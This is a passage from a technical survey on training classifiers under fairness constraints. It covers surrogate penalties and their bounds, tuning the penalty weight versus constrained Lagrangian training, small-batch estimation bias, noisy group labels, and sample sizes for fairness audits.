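| Sigmoid | 80.2% | 3.3 | 88.9% | 2.1 | 62.9% | 3.4 |
| Sharpened sigmoid | 80.5% | 2.9 | 88.9% | 1.4 | 62.7% | 3.0 |

Every surrogate removed at least two-thirds of the gap, so even a poor one can work on a simple model. The sharpened sigmoid left the smallest gap on all three datasets, but the difference from the plain sigmoid was always less than one standard deviation. It also had an extra setting to tune, the sharpening factor, which the researchers chose from 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 based on fairness on validation data.

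The Bank results mean little because only 11% of the clients took out a deposit. A model that predicted that no client would take one out would be right about 89% of the time and have no gap. On Adult, the linear surrogate left a larger gap than the sigmoids but lost less accuracy. There is only one result per surrogate, so part of the difference could come from how strongly each penalty acted.

### Balanced surrogates

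Yao and colleagues also propose correcting the surrogate gap directly, by multiplying group B's surrogate by a factor $b$. If $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the groups' average surrogate values and $H$ is the hard gap, the surrogate gap disappears when

$$b = \frac{m_A - H}{m_B}.$$

In the example with the plain sigmoid, $b$ is (0.6 − 0.5)/0.6 = 1/6. The corrected penalty compares 0.6 with 0.1, which gives the true gap of 0.50. The method then trains the model with this factor, calculates a new one, and repeats until the factor settles.

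The correction is exact only for the model that produced the factor, because $b$ stays fixed during the next round of training while the decisions change. With a factor of 1/6, a change in group B's average also counts only a sixth as much as the same change in group A's.

Balancing reduced the hard gap for the unbounded surrogates in eight of nine tests, usually by less than a point, and left it unchanged in the ninth. For the two sigmoids, it increased the gap in three of six tests. On Adult, the sharpened sigmoid's gap rose from 2.9 to 3.7 points. A developer who already uses a sigmoid has little reason to add balancing.

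### A bound on the hard disparity

If sharpening moves every score close to 0 or 1, the sharpened gap does limit the hard gap. Suppose every sharpened score is within $\gamma$ of 0 or 1, with $\gamma$ below one half. Let $r_g$ be group $g$'s actual selection rate and $m_g$ its average sharpened score. Each accepted person contributes between $1-\gamma$ and 1 to the average, and each rejected person between 0 and $\gamma$, so

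$$(1-\gamma)\,r_g \;\le\; m_g \;\le\; (1-\gamma)\,r_g + \gamma.$$

Now suppose group A has the higher selection rate and the averages differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Then

$$(1-\gamma)\,r_A \le m_A \le m_B + \varepsilon \le (1-\gamma)\,r_B + \gamma + \varepsilon,$$

and therefore

$$r_A - r_B \le \frac{\varepsilon+\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.05 and the sharpened gap is at most 0.02, the hard gap cannot exceed 0.074. In the worked example with a factor of 5, $\gamma$ is 0.116 and the sharpened gap is 0.377, so the hard gap cannot exceed 0.56. The actual hard gap is 0.50.

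A few scores in the middle weaken the bound considerably. If shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ of the two groups have scores further than $\gamma$ from both 0 and 1, the numerator grows by $(p_A+p_B)(\tfrac12-\gamma)$. With a tenth of each group in the middle, the limit rises from 7.4 to 16.8 points.

Yao and colleagues give a tighter bound, $\varepsilon/2 + \gamma$, for the sharpened sigmoid, but it cannot be right for a surrogate that lies between 0 and 1, as the sigmoid does. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, every sharpened score becomes a yes-or-no decision, so the hard gap must equal the sharpened gap, not half of it. The proof in the paper's appendix assumes a surrogate that is antisymmetric and passes through zero at the threshold, so it runs from −1 to 1. Every gap is twice as large on that scale, so the bound holds for that surrogate.

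Khatti and colleagues restate the result for a surrogate between 0 and 1 as $\varepsilon + \gamma$. This is nearly right, but the gap can be slightly larger. Suppose group A has nine people with sharpened scores of 0.9, and group B has eight people with scores of almost 1 and one with 0.1. Both averages are 0.9 and $\gamma$ is 0.1, so the printed bound is 0.1 plus a negligible $\varepsilon$. The model accepts all of group A and eight-ninths of group B, a gap of 0.111, which is exactly the maximum allowed by the bound with $1-\gamma$ in the denominator.

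*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* gives a bound that tolerates some scores near the threshold. It sharpens the score's distance from 0.5 by a factor of $1/t$, and assumes that the density of scores in each group is at most $L$ within a distance $\delta$ of the threshold. The surrogate gap is then at most

$$4Lt\log 2 + 2e^{-\delta/t}.$$

For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, $L$ is 1 and $\delta$ is 0.5, so the limit is 0.14 for a factor of 20 and 0.03 for a factor of 100. If scores are five times as dense near the threshold, the factor must be about five times as large to give the same guarantee.

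None of these conditions is part of the penalty. Limiting the sharpened gap does not keep scores away from the threshold, so a developer has to check the conditions after training, and by then it is easier to count the decisions directly. *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020) makes the same objection to an earlier bound for linear surrogates.

### Linear surrogates that miss the disparity

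Lohaus and colleagues show that a linear surrogate does not depend on the model's intercept, the constant added to every logit. Adding 1 to every logit in the worked example raises both groups' averages by 1, so the linear gap stays at −0.27. But the model now accepts everyone, and the hard gap falls from 50 points to zero. Subtracting 1 instead also leaves the linear gap at −0.27, but the model then accepts no one in group A and half of group B.

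They found the same problem on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The models used 38 yes-or-no descriptions of each image to predict whether the person was smiling, and the groups were women and men. The table gives results for linear models.

| Method | Linear gap | Hard gap | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.51 | 0.25 | 16% |
| Linear gap constrained to zero | 0.02 | 0.21 | 16% |
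| SearchFair | 0.42 | 0.02 | 19% |

The constraint almost eliminated the linear gap on test data but left most of the hard gap. SearchFair, the method Lohaus and colleagues propose, produced a model with nearly equal selection rates despite a large linear gap.

Flexible models make the problem worse, because they can change the logits for a few people without changing many decisions. In a test on the Adult dataset with a flexible model and weak regularisation, tightening the limit on the linear gap had no effect on the hard gap.

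Surrogates with guarantees can fail differently, by imposing constraints that no model can satisfy. Wu and colleagues combined an upper and a lower bound on the hard gap. On one small artificial dataset, Lohaus and colleagues found that no model could satisfy both bounds unless the permitted gap was above 1.13, which is larger than any real gap can be.

SearchFair trains with a convex surrogate but measures each model's hard gap. Its penalty omits the square or absolute value, so a larger penalty weight can push the disparity past zero and favour the other group. The search starts with two weights whose models favour opposite groups, trains a model with the weight halfway between them, and keeps the half of the range in which the hard gap changes sign. After ten rounds, the range is about a thousandth of its original width. Lohaus and colleagues prove that some weight between the two starting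 points gives a model with no disparity, provided the training problem is strongly convex and meets some technical conditions. That model may still be poor. On Adult, the methods that achieved demographic parity predicted nearly the same outcome for everyone.

Recent work still uses averages in place of counts of actual decisions. *Online Augmented Plug-in Inference for Multi-group Fair Prediction* (2026) penalises differences in average decision scores, and acknowledges that reducing the penalty need not reduce the gap in decisions. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* presents network layers that enforce fairness constraints exactly, but the guarantee covers only average outputs.

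### Penalties that overwhelm the loss

A signed penalty with a linear surrogate can also make the total loss fall without limit, as Bendekgey and Sudderth proved in *Scalable and Stable Surrogates for Flexible Classifiers with Fairness Constraints* (2021).

Suppose 10% of group A and 2% of group B have some feature, and 1% of all people both have it and are actual positives. Group A is the favoured group, so the penalty is λ × (average logit in A − average logit in B). Each time the feature's weight falls by 1, the penalty falls by 0.08λ. Once the weight is very negative, each such step also raises the average cross-entropy by about 0.01, because the model is increasingly wrong about the positives who have the feature. If λ is above 0.01/0.08 = 0.125, every further step reduces the total loss, so training never reaches a minimum.

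Bendekgey and Sudderth calculated a critical λ of about 0.066 for the Adult dataset, set by the indicator for people who work in protective services. Above that value, the cross-entropy became very large, but accuracy barely changed because only 4% of the people have that occupation. A developer who monitored only accuracy could easily miss the failure.

A single outlier can also greatly reduce the accuracy of a model trained with a linear penalty. On an artificial dataset, such a model had an accuracy of 0.74 and a hard gap of 0.03. Adding one extreme point lowered its accuracy at the same gap to 0.53, but did not affect the model trained without a penalty. Neural networks are especially vulnerable because they can learn a feature that makes the penalty very negative. On the CelebA images, the linear penalty failed almost immediately.

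This also limits SearchFair, which has no suitable range of weights to search if the loss falls without limit before the disparity changes sign. In a neural network, the hard gap may also jump as the weight changes. Squared and absolute penalties cannot fall below zero, so they avoid the unbounded loss, but they still have a surrogate gap.

Bendekgey and Sudderth propose three replacements:

- **Log-sigmoid difference.** For actual negatives, the log-sigmoid is the same as the cross-entropy, so a penalty on the FPR gap only changes how much each negative counts. With the lender's group sizes, negatives in group A are 25% of all applicants and those in group B are 45%. If A had the higher FPR, a λ of 0.1 would give them weights of 1 + 0.1/0.25 = 1.40 and 1 − 0.1/0.45 = 0.78. The total loss cannot run away while both weights are positive. But the penalty compares group losses, so equal losses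 can again hide unequal error rates.
- **Log-sigmoid sum.** The selection-rate gap equals the acceptance rate in A plus the rejection rate in B, minus 1. Replacing both rates with rescaled log-sigmoids gives a surrogate that is never below the hard gap.
- **Sigmoid.** This surrogate is bounded, so the penalty cannot run away, but training may stop at a poor local minimum.

The guarantee for the log-sigmoid sum is loose. In the worked example, the surrogate is 1.27 and the hard gap is 0.50. The surrogate is at least 1 even if both groups have identical score distributions, so forcing it down to 0.05 would require a model that strongly favours group B. Bendekgey and Sudderth avoid this by raising λ only until the hard gap is small enough, without setting a target for the surrogate.

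In tests, the log-sigmoid sum never diverged but gave less accurate probabilities, and the sigmoid was slightly less accurate on large image and text datasets. The log-sigmoid difference performed very well despite its weaker guarantee.

### Moving the threshold after training

A penalty that equalises decisions at one threshold may leave them unequal at another. Suppose training with the sharpened penalty lowers the scores of two people in group A from 0.6 to 0.4 and leaves group B unchanged. The sharpened averages are then 0.50 and 0.51, and the model accepts half of each group at a threshold of 0.5. If the lender later lowers the threshold to 0.35, the model accepts everyone in group A and half of group B, which restores the original disparity.

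Lenders have good reasons to move a threshold, such as a change in the cost of defaults or in the money available to lend. Recalibrating the scores can have the same effect as moving the threshold if it moves people across 0.5, even when both groups' scores are recalibrated with the same formula.

Developers should therefore choose the threshold before training and centre the surrogate on it. For a threshold $\tau$, this means replacing $wz$ in the sharpened sigmoid with

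$$w\left(z-\log\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\right).$$

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* trains and audits a separate model for each threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. If the threshold is likely to change often, a penalty that encourages the score to be independent of group is a better choice than training a model for each threshold.

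## Setting the penalty weight, the batches and the constraints

After choosing a surrogate, developers have to decide how much weight to give it in the training loss, usually by trial and error. The penalty has no effect if its weight is too small, while too large a weight produces a model that treats the groups equally only because its predictions are almost uninformative.

### Tuning the penalty weight

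A typical search has seven steps:

1. Split the data into training, validation and test sets, with the same mix of groups and true labels in each.
2. Train a model with λ at zero, and record its loss and disparity.
3. Put the penalty on a standard scale, for instance by dividing it by its value for that first model.
4. Train models with a range of weights spaced by a constant factor, such as 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and so on up to 30, using several random seeds for each.
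5. Measure each model's accuracy and its disparity in actual decisions on the validation set, at the threshold the organisation will use.
6. Discard every model that another model beats.
7. Choose one of the remaining models, and use the test set only for that one.

Without step 3, the effect of a given λ depends on the penalty's formula. A TPR gap of 0.20 adds 0.20λ to the loss if the penalty is the absolute gap, but only 0.04λ if it is the squared gap. Mondal and colleagues standardise differently, dividing each objective's gradient by the largest loss of any training example. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so one person's loss can determine the divisor. If the model gives someone's true label a probability of 0.001, that person's loss is 6.9, and this becomes the divisor even if nobody else's loss exceeds 3.

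In step 6, one model beats another if it is at least as good on both accuracy and disparity and better on at least one. The models that no other model beats form the Pareto front. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, report a small sweep that illustrates this. They trained a network to predict which people in Oklahoma earned over $50,000, with white and non-white people as the groups, and added a fairret penalty on differences in soft accuracy. They wanted the groups' average cross-entropies to differ by no more than 0.005. The table gives the loss and the violation of that limit on validation data, averaged over five runs.

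| λ | Cross-entropy | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.406 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.406 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.421 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 0.539 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.676 | 0.001 |

The model with a weight of 1 beats those with weights of 0 and 2, so the Pareto front contains the models with weights of 1, 3 and 4. It is uncertain whether weight 1 is really better than weight 2, because their violations differ by only 0.002 and the standard deviations are at least 0.006. A model on the Pareto front may still not be useful. The model with a weight of 4 has a loss barely below 0.693, which is the loss from giving everyone a score of 0.5. Developers should therefore set a minimum accuracy before making the choice in step 7.

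### Why a weight does not promise a disparity

In this sweep, raising λ from 0 to 2 added 0.015 to the loss, and raising it from 2 to 3 added another 0.118. The steps are uneven because λ sets a price, not a level. If $L^*(d)$ is the lowest loss that any model can reach with disparity $d$, then the best model for a given λ satisfies

$$\lambda = -\frac{dL^*}{dd},$$

provided the curve is smooth and the disparity is above zero. Training reduces the disparity until a further small reduction would cost λ times as much in loss. Where that happens depends on the data. Suppose the curve is $0.35 + 0.5(0.20-d)^2$ for one dataset and $0.35 + 5(0.20-d)^2$ for another. With a λ of 0.1, the disparity falls from 0.20 to 0.10 in the first case and only to 0.19 in the second.

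Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that this makes fixed weights unsuitable for non-negotiable requirements. In their example, at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero, and finding an acceptable weight by repeatedly halving the range took seven full training runs. They also warn that a developer can relax a fairness requirement by lowering λ while appearing to do ordinary tuning. An auditor would notice much more easily if a stated limit were raised from 0.02 to 0.05.

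### Trade-offs that a sweep misses

Some good models are not the best choice at any weight. Suppose a lender could train only these three:

| Model | Loss | Disparity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 + 0.20λ |
| Y | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.38 + 0.10λ |
| Z | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

No model beats Y on both measures, and a lender that can accept a disparity of 0.10 should prefer Y to Z. But Y has a lower total than X only if λ is above 0.8, and a lower total than Z only if λ is below 0.2. No λ meets both conditions, so training selects X when λ is below 0.5 and Z when it is above 0.5.

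This happens because Y lies above the straight line between X and Z, which has a loss of 0.35 at a disparity of 0.10. Minimising a weighted sum can reach only the points where the frontier coincides with its convex envelope, which is the curve left after replacing every such bulge with a straight line. Ramirez and colleagues give a continuous example in which the loss is $\cos x$ and the quantity to limit is $\sin x$, for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$. With a limit of 0.5, the lowest possible loss is 0.87. A weight below 1 gives a loss of 0 but makes $\sin x$ equal to 1, which breaks the limit, while a weight above 1 reduces $\sin x$ to 0 but raises the loss to 1.

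A sweep may still find a model like Y by accident, since training a neural network rarely reaches the exact minimum. A large jump in disparity between neighbouring weights suggests that the frontier may have such a gap, which trying weights in between may not fill.

### Stating a limit

The alternative is to choose the largest acceptable disparity $\varepsilon$ and minimise $L(\theta)$ subject to $D(\theta)\le\varepsilon$. The Lagrangian turns this into a loss with an adjustable weight:

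$$L(\theta) + \lambda\,[D(\theta)-\varepsilon], \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

Training alternates between two updates. The first changes the weight, now called a multiplier, according to the current violation:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda + \eta\,[D(\theta)-\varepsilon]\}.$$

The second step is an ordinary gradient step on the parameters, using the new multiplier λ. If the limit is 0.05, the gap is 0.20 and the step size $\eta$ is 0.5, λ rises by 0.075 at each update. Once the gap has fallen to 0.03, λ falls by 0.01 per update, and the ordinary loss counts for more again. A fixed penalty is the special case in which $\eta$ is zero. For equalised odds, the TPR gap and the FPR gap each have their own limit and multiplier. A multiplier that keeps growing often means that no model can meet the limit.

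The multiplier's update uses the disparity's value but not its gradient. Developers can therefore measure the disparity from the model's actual decisions for this update and use the surrogate only to update the parameters, as Cotter and colleagues do. If they use the surrogate for both updates, the limit applies only to the surrogate.

Ramirez and colleagues compared the two approaches on a task in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. Weights up to 1 left the average at 54% or below, and the next weight, 2.15, raised it to 75% or more. A finer grid might have found a suitable weight in between. They also used the same 20 values as step sizes for the multiplier in the constrained approach, and 15 of them reached the target. The constrained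 model's accuracy was 84%, compared with 74% for the nearest penalised model. Updating the multiplier added about 5% to the training time on this task and under 2% on a larger one.

In 2020, Padala and Gujar used this approach in *FNNC* to train two-layer networks, taking one gradient step for the parameters and one for the multiplier in each iteration. They used batches of 500 or 1,000 people, and in one set of tests they limited the demographic parity gap to 0.01.

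Their equalised odds result on the Adult data is harder to interpret. They report false positive rates of 0.123 for women and 0.113 for men, false negative rates of 0.080 and 0.081, and an accuracy of 85%. With base rates of 11% and 31%, error rates that low would give an accuracy of at least 88%. The likely explanation is that their formulas divide the number of errors of each type by the size of the whole group, instead of by the number of actual negatives or positives. Under those formulas, the lender from the first section would have false positive rates of 0.15 and 0.27, even though it satisfies equalised odds exactly.

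### Damping and switching

The basic updates can oscillate. The multiplier accumulates past violations, so it is still high when the disparity first drops below the limit, and training overshoots. The augmented Lagrangian adds a squared term, which for a limit that must hold with equality is

$$L(\theta) + \lambda\,[D(\theta)-\varepsilon] + \frac{\rho}{2}\,[D(\theta)-\varepsilon]^2.$$

The disparity's gradient then has the weight $\lambda+\rho\,[D(\theta)-\varepsilon]$, which responds immediately to the current violation. With a λ of 0.75, a ρ of 5 and a disparity 0.02 below the limit, the weight drops to 0.65. For an upper limit, the weight works the same way but cannot fall below zero. Ramirez and colleagues found that an equivalent form of damping solved their cosine example at every limit they tried, whereas the basic updates do not converge on it. The damping coefficient also needs tuning.

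Switching methods use no multiplier. At each step, the computer estimates the disparity on a batch. It then updates the model to reduce the ordinary loss if the violation is within a small tolerance, and to reduce the disparity otherwise.

### A benchmark of constrained training

Kliachkin and colleagues compared these methods on the Oklahoma data, which has 17,917 records and base rates of 30.8% for white people and 20.7% for non-white people. They tested the augmented Lagrangian with and without a smoothing term that keeps the parameters close to their recent average. They also tested a switching method and Stochastic Ghost, which solves a small optimisation problem to find the direction of each step. None of these methods has been proved to converge for neural networks with constraints of this kind.

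The table gives test results in percent, averaged over ten runs. The last two columns are the paper's measures of demographic parity and equalised odds. With two groups, each measure is half the gap between the groups, and the equalised odds measure averages the half-gaps in TPR and FPR.

| Method | Error rate | Demographic parity | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 20.9 | 9.8 | 15.5 |
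| Fairret penalty, λ = 3 | 21.1 | 9.1 | 14.1 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 24.4 | 5.8 | 11.4 |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 22.3 | 8.3 | 10.8 |
| Switching | 21.2 | 10.3 | 16.8 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 23.9 | 8.6 | 12.3 |

The smoothed augmented Lagrangian reduced the equalised odds measure by 30% and raised the error rate by 1.4 points. Switching did worse than training without a penalty on all three measures. Stochastic Ghost varied most between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points on equalised odds.

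The constraint limited the difference between the groups' losses, which none of these columns measures. The switching method met that limit best on the training data, but mainly by moving everyone's scores towards the middle. Its validation loss was 0.567, whereas giving everyone the overall share of high earners as a score would give a loss of at most 0.62. The Wasserstein distance between the groups' scores fell from 0.183 to 0.018, but the errors remained as unequal as before.

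The second experiment compares the penalty and the constraints more directly, because both use the same quantity. The task was to predict income in Virginia, with five groups defined by marital status. Each group's loss had to be within 0.05 of the average of the groups' losses. The table gives validation results, with ranges where several settings are shown together.

| Method | Cross-entropy | Largest violation |
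|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.432 | 0.075 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.3 | 0.475 | 0.030 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.4 | 0.512 | 0.001 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.550 | 0.000 |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian, four settings | 0.530–0.542 | 0.000 |
| Switching, selected setting | 0.519 | 0.001 |
| Stochastic Ghost, all settings | 0.514–0.619 | 0.000–0.029 |

A penalty weight of 0.4 gave the lowest loss of any model that almost met the limit, but a weight of 0.3 clearly broke the limit and a weight of 0.5 raised the loss by 0.038. The smoothed augmented Lagrangian met the limit with all four settings, and its loss hardly changed between them. Constrained training was therefore easier to control here, but it did not produce a better model than a well-tuned penalty.

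As printed, the benchmark's formula for the equalised odds constraints adds the signed loss differences for positives and negatives, so a difference in one direction can cancel a difference in the other. Developers who adopt these constraints can avoid this by limiting the two differences separately.

### What goes wrong in small batches

Most networks train on small random batches. This works for cross-entropy because the average loss of a random batch is an unbiased estimate of the average loss over the whole dataset. A disparity is harder to estimate because each batch must contain enough people from every group that the criterion compares.

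Suppose group B's actual positives make up 1% of the data and group A's make up 10%. A batch of 64 contains none of group B's positives with probability $0.99^{64}$, or about 53%, and group B's soft TPR is then zero divided by zero. If the program skips the penalty for such batches, it applies it in fewer than half of all steps, which is roughly like halving λ.

The estimate is also biased when the batch contains positives from both groups. Even if the true gap is zero, chance makes the batch gap positive in some batches and negative in others, so the average absolute gap is above zero. The next table assumes equal true soft TPRs and a standard deviation of 0.25 for the scores of actual positives in each group. The last column is approximate and leaves out batches with no positives from group B.

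| Batch size | Average number of positives from B | Chance of none | Average absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.6 | 53% | 0.20 |
| 256 | 2.6 | 8% | 0.14 |
| 1,024 | 10 | below 0.01% | 0.07 |
| 4,096 | 41 | almost zero | 0.03 |

Buyl and colleagues measured the same effect with the SmoothMax penalty. Small batches overestimated the penalty, but with batches of about 1,024 people or more, the average was close to the value for all 39,133 people in the test set. They used batches of 4,096 to be safe. They tested demographic parity, which uses everyone in a group. Equal opportunity can need much larger batches because it uses only the actual positives.

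Squaring the gap does not remove the bias. If $\hat g$ is the batch gap and $g$ the true gap, then

$$E[\hat g^2] = g^2 + \text{Var}(\hat g).$$

The variance depends on how spread out the scores are within each group, so a squared penalty on small batches also rewards the model for giving all the positives in a group similar scores, which has nothing to do with fairness. An absolute penalty pushes the groups further apart whenever the batch gap has the wrong sign, which happens about 27% of the time if the true gap is 0.05 and the batch size is 1,024.

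Constrained training has a related problem when the limit is on the absolute gap, because batch noise biases that gap upward. If the limit is 0.05 and the average gap in batches of 1,024 is 0.07 even when the true gap is zero, the multiplier keeps growing although the model already meets the limit. The solution is to write the limit as two signed constraints, $\text{TPR}_A-\text{TPR}_B\le\varepsilon$ and $\text{TPR}_B-\text{TPR}_A\le\varepsilon$. Signed gaps don't have this bias, and the change adds only a second multiplier. The multipliers still fluctuate with the noise in each batch, which Ramirez and colleagues consider an unsolved problem in constrained training.

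### Better estimates of the disparity

The simplest remedy is a larger batch, but this needs more memory and gives fewer updates per pass through the data. Adding up the gradients from several small batches, a common way to save memory, doesn't help because each gradient already contains the bias.

Stratified batches contain a fixed number of people from each combination of group and true label. With 16 from each of the four combinations, a batch of 64 estimates the gap about as precisely as a random batch of 1,024. But group B's positives then make up 25% of the batch instead of 1%. *FairBatch* (2020) points out that the gradient therefore estimates a reweighted loss, not the overall loss. To correct this, developers can multiply each person's cross-entropy by their combination's share of the data divided by its share of the batch. This weight is 0.04 for group B's positives. Developers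 can also draw a separate stratified batch for the disparity alone, which takes more computation. Either way, the model sees the same few people from group B repeatedly, which makes overfitting more likely.

Running averages work with small random batches. The program keeps an estimate of each group's soft TPR and, after each batch, replaces it with a weighted average of, say, 95% the old estimate and 5% the new batch's value. For a squared penalty, it multiplies the gap between the running averages by the gradient of the current batch's gap. This reduces the noise, but the averages partly reflect older versions of the model. If the parameters change quickly, training may keep adjusting the model to reduce the gap after it has closed.

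Using two independent batches removes the bias from the gradient estimate of a squared penalty. This gradient is twice the gap multiplied by the gap's gradient, and estimating both factors from one batch biases the product because they share the same chance errors. The smoothed augmented Lagrangian in the benchmark estimates one factor from each batch. The second batch adds computation, and each estimate is still noisy.

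*Metrizing Fairness* (Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn, 2022) removes the bias from penalties that compare whole score distributions, such as the squared MMD. The method draws batches of random size and uses estimators designed for averages over pairs of people. This sampling biases the ordinary loss, so the method corrects that too. It works only for certain squared distances, not for an absolute gap.

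### Learning all the trade-offs at once

A sweep over ten weights with five seeds takes 50 training runs. Gupta and colleagues tried to avoid this in their 2025 work on toxic speech with a hypernetwork, a network that generates the weights of another network. Their objective is

$$\alpha L + (1-\alpha) D, \qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

The hypernetwork, called SUHNPF, learns which classifier weights suit each value of α. Once it is trained, a user can compare the results for several values, choose one and extract the corresponding classifier without retraining. According to Gupta and colleagues, the method takes the equivalent of a small constant number of ordinary training runs, however many values of α the user examines.

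They tested it on the same tweets and online comments, using a BERT classifier and three fairness terms: GAP, the class-wise loss and an adversarial penalty. They set α to 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. As α fell, so did the accuracy gap and overall accuracy, though overall accuracy stayed fairly steady with GAP and the class-wise loss. GAP gave the smallest accuracy gap at each value of α. With the adversarial penalty, overall accuracy fell by about as much as the gap did.

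Gupta and colleagues write that α has a strict mathematical interpretation that λ lacks. But dividing their objective by α gives the usual one with

$$\lambda = \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha},$$

so an α of 0.25 is a λ of 3, and an α of 0.5 is a λ of 1. It promises a particular disparity no more than λ does, and it also depends on the scales of the two terms. The main advantage is that users can compare many trade-offs cheaply before they commit to one.

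With an α of 0, the objective contains no term for accuracy, and a model that gave everyone a score of 0.5 would have a GAP of zero. The objective alone therefore does not explain why the models trained with this setting remained accurate. The tests also involved training only the final classification layer, so they do not show how well the method works when a hypernetwork must generate all the weights of a large model.

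### Missing and noisy group labels

All these methods require data on people's groups during training, even if the finished model does not use it. Many organisations lack this data, sometimes because the law restricts its collection, and some estimate it instead. Gupta and colleagues, for example, acknowledge that the inferred dialect labels for their tweets are noisy and only a weak stand-in for race.

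Errors in the labels usually hide part of the disparity. If a label is wrong independently of the score within each true group, then

$$\text{measured gap} = \big[P(A \mid \text{labelled } A) - P(A \mid \text{labelled } B)\big]\times\text{true gap}.$$

Suppose 90% of the people labelled A belong to group A, and so do 20% of those labelled B. The measured gap is then 70% of the true gap, so a model that just meets a limit of 0.05 has a true gap of 0.071. For equal opportunity, the two percentages must be calculated among actual positives. A developer who can estimate them from a small sample with reliable labels can tighten the limit to compensate. The correction fails if errors in the group labels are related to the model's score, for instance if a dialect model fails to identify the writers whom the toxicity model treats differently.

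The fairret library also accepts probabilities of group membership, so a person can count as 0.9 of a member of group A and 0.1 of a member of group B. This avoids assigning each person to a single group, but the measured gap between groups still differs from the true gap. If half the people have a 0.9 probability of belonging to A and the other half 0.1, and those probabilities are accurate, assigning everyone to the likelier group gives a measured gap that is 80% of the true one, while weighting people by the probabilities gives only 64%.

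When some people's group labels are missing, developers can calculate the penalty from the people whose group they know and the ordinary loss from everyone. This works if the people with and without group labels are similar. Suppose 60% of group B's positives state their group and have an average score of 0.70, while the other 40% do not and average 0.40. Group B's true soft TPR is 0.58, but the penalty uses 0.70. If group A's soft TPR is also 0.70, the penalty is zero despite a gap of 0.12. Treating "not stated" as a separate group would at least reveal the low scores.

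## Testing the trained model

A penalty that falls during training does not prove that the model treats the groups more equally. As *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* points out, soft penalties and surrogates cannot guarantee that a fairness constraint holds. A reviewer should therefore ask for results on data that nobody used for training or tuning, including:

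- actual decisions at the threshold the organisation will use, because soft rates can be equal when decisions are not
- every group's TPR, FPR, accuracy and selection rate
- the same figures for a model trained without the penalty
- an interval around each figure, and its spread over several random seeds

Suppose the lender from the first section reached equalised odds by adding a penalty. Its report might contain these figures, with 95% margins of error:

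| | Group A, no penalty | Group A, penalty | Group B, no penalty | Group B, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.85 ± 0.07 | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 0.65 ± 0.21 | 0.80 ± 0.18 |
| FPR | 0.25 ± 0.08 | 0.30 ± 0.09 | 0.20 ± 0.06 | 0.30 ± 0.07 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 ± 0.06 | 0.75 ± 0.06 | 0.79 ± 0.06 | 0.71 ± 0.06 |
| Selection rate | 0.55 ± 0.07 | 0.55 ± 0.07 | 0.25 ± 0.06 | 0.35 ± 0.07 |

The penalty reduces the TPR gap from 0.20 to zero and the FPR gap from 0.05 to zero, but both error rates get worse in group A. In group B, three more creditworthy people get loans, but so do 18 more people who will default. If the lender reported only the gaps, the penalty would look like a complete success. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, criticise the usual practice of reducing the groups' results to one measure of inequality, because readers then cannot tell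 who gained and who lost. Gupta and colleagues avoid this by publishing each group's balanced accuracy, which shows which groups GAP made worse off, but they do not give each group's TPR and FPR.

### Sampling error

If $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the numbers of actual positives in the test data, the standard error of the TPR gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{TPR}_A(1-\text{TPR}_A)}{P_A}+\frac{\text{TPR}_B(1-\text{TPR}_B)}{P_B}}.$$

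With a TPR of 0.80 in both groups, 100 positives in group A and 20 in group B, the standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{0.0016+0.0080}$, or 0.098. The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured gap, so for a gap of 0.15 it runs from −0.04 to 0.34. The lender cannot distinguish that gap from zero or from 0.30. Testing more people from group A would barely narrow the interval, because group B's 20 positives account for five-sixths of the variance.

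The same test data measure the other gaps more precisely:

| Gap | Standard error | Smallest gap distinguishable from zero |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.098 | 0.19 |
| FPR | 0.057 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy | 0.044 | 0.09 |
| Selection rate | 0.049 | 0.10 |

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, show how to plan a large enough test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of $d$ at the 5% level, an auditor needs

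$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}\left(\frac{\sigma_A^2}{p}+\frac{\sigma_B^2}{1-p}\right)$$

people, where $p$ is the share drawn from group A. For the TPR, $\sigma_g^2$ is TPR(1 − TPR) divided by the group's base rate. The lender would need about 1,340 applicants, half from each group, to detect a gap of 0.15. Drawing 31% from group A and 69% from group B would reduce that to about 1,170. Detecting a gap of 0.05 takes nine times as many people. In an income prediction example, Singh and colleagues found that testing for a TPR gap took about 1.6 times as much data as testing for a selection-rate gap. For the lender the ratio is about four, because so few people in group B would repay.

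An unfair model can easily pass a small test if the auditor has to prove that a gap exists. Singh and colleagues suggest that internal audits might reverse the burden of proof and require the developer to show that the gap is within a stated tolerance. The whole interval then has to fit inside the tolerance. For a tolerance of 0.05, the lender would need about 5,900 applicants in its present proportions, even if the measured TPR gap were zero.

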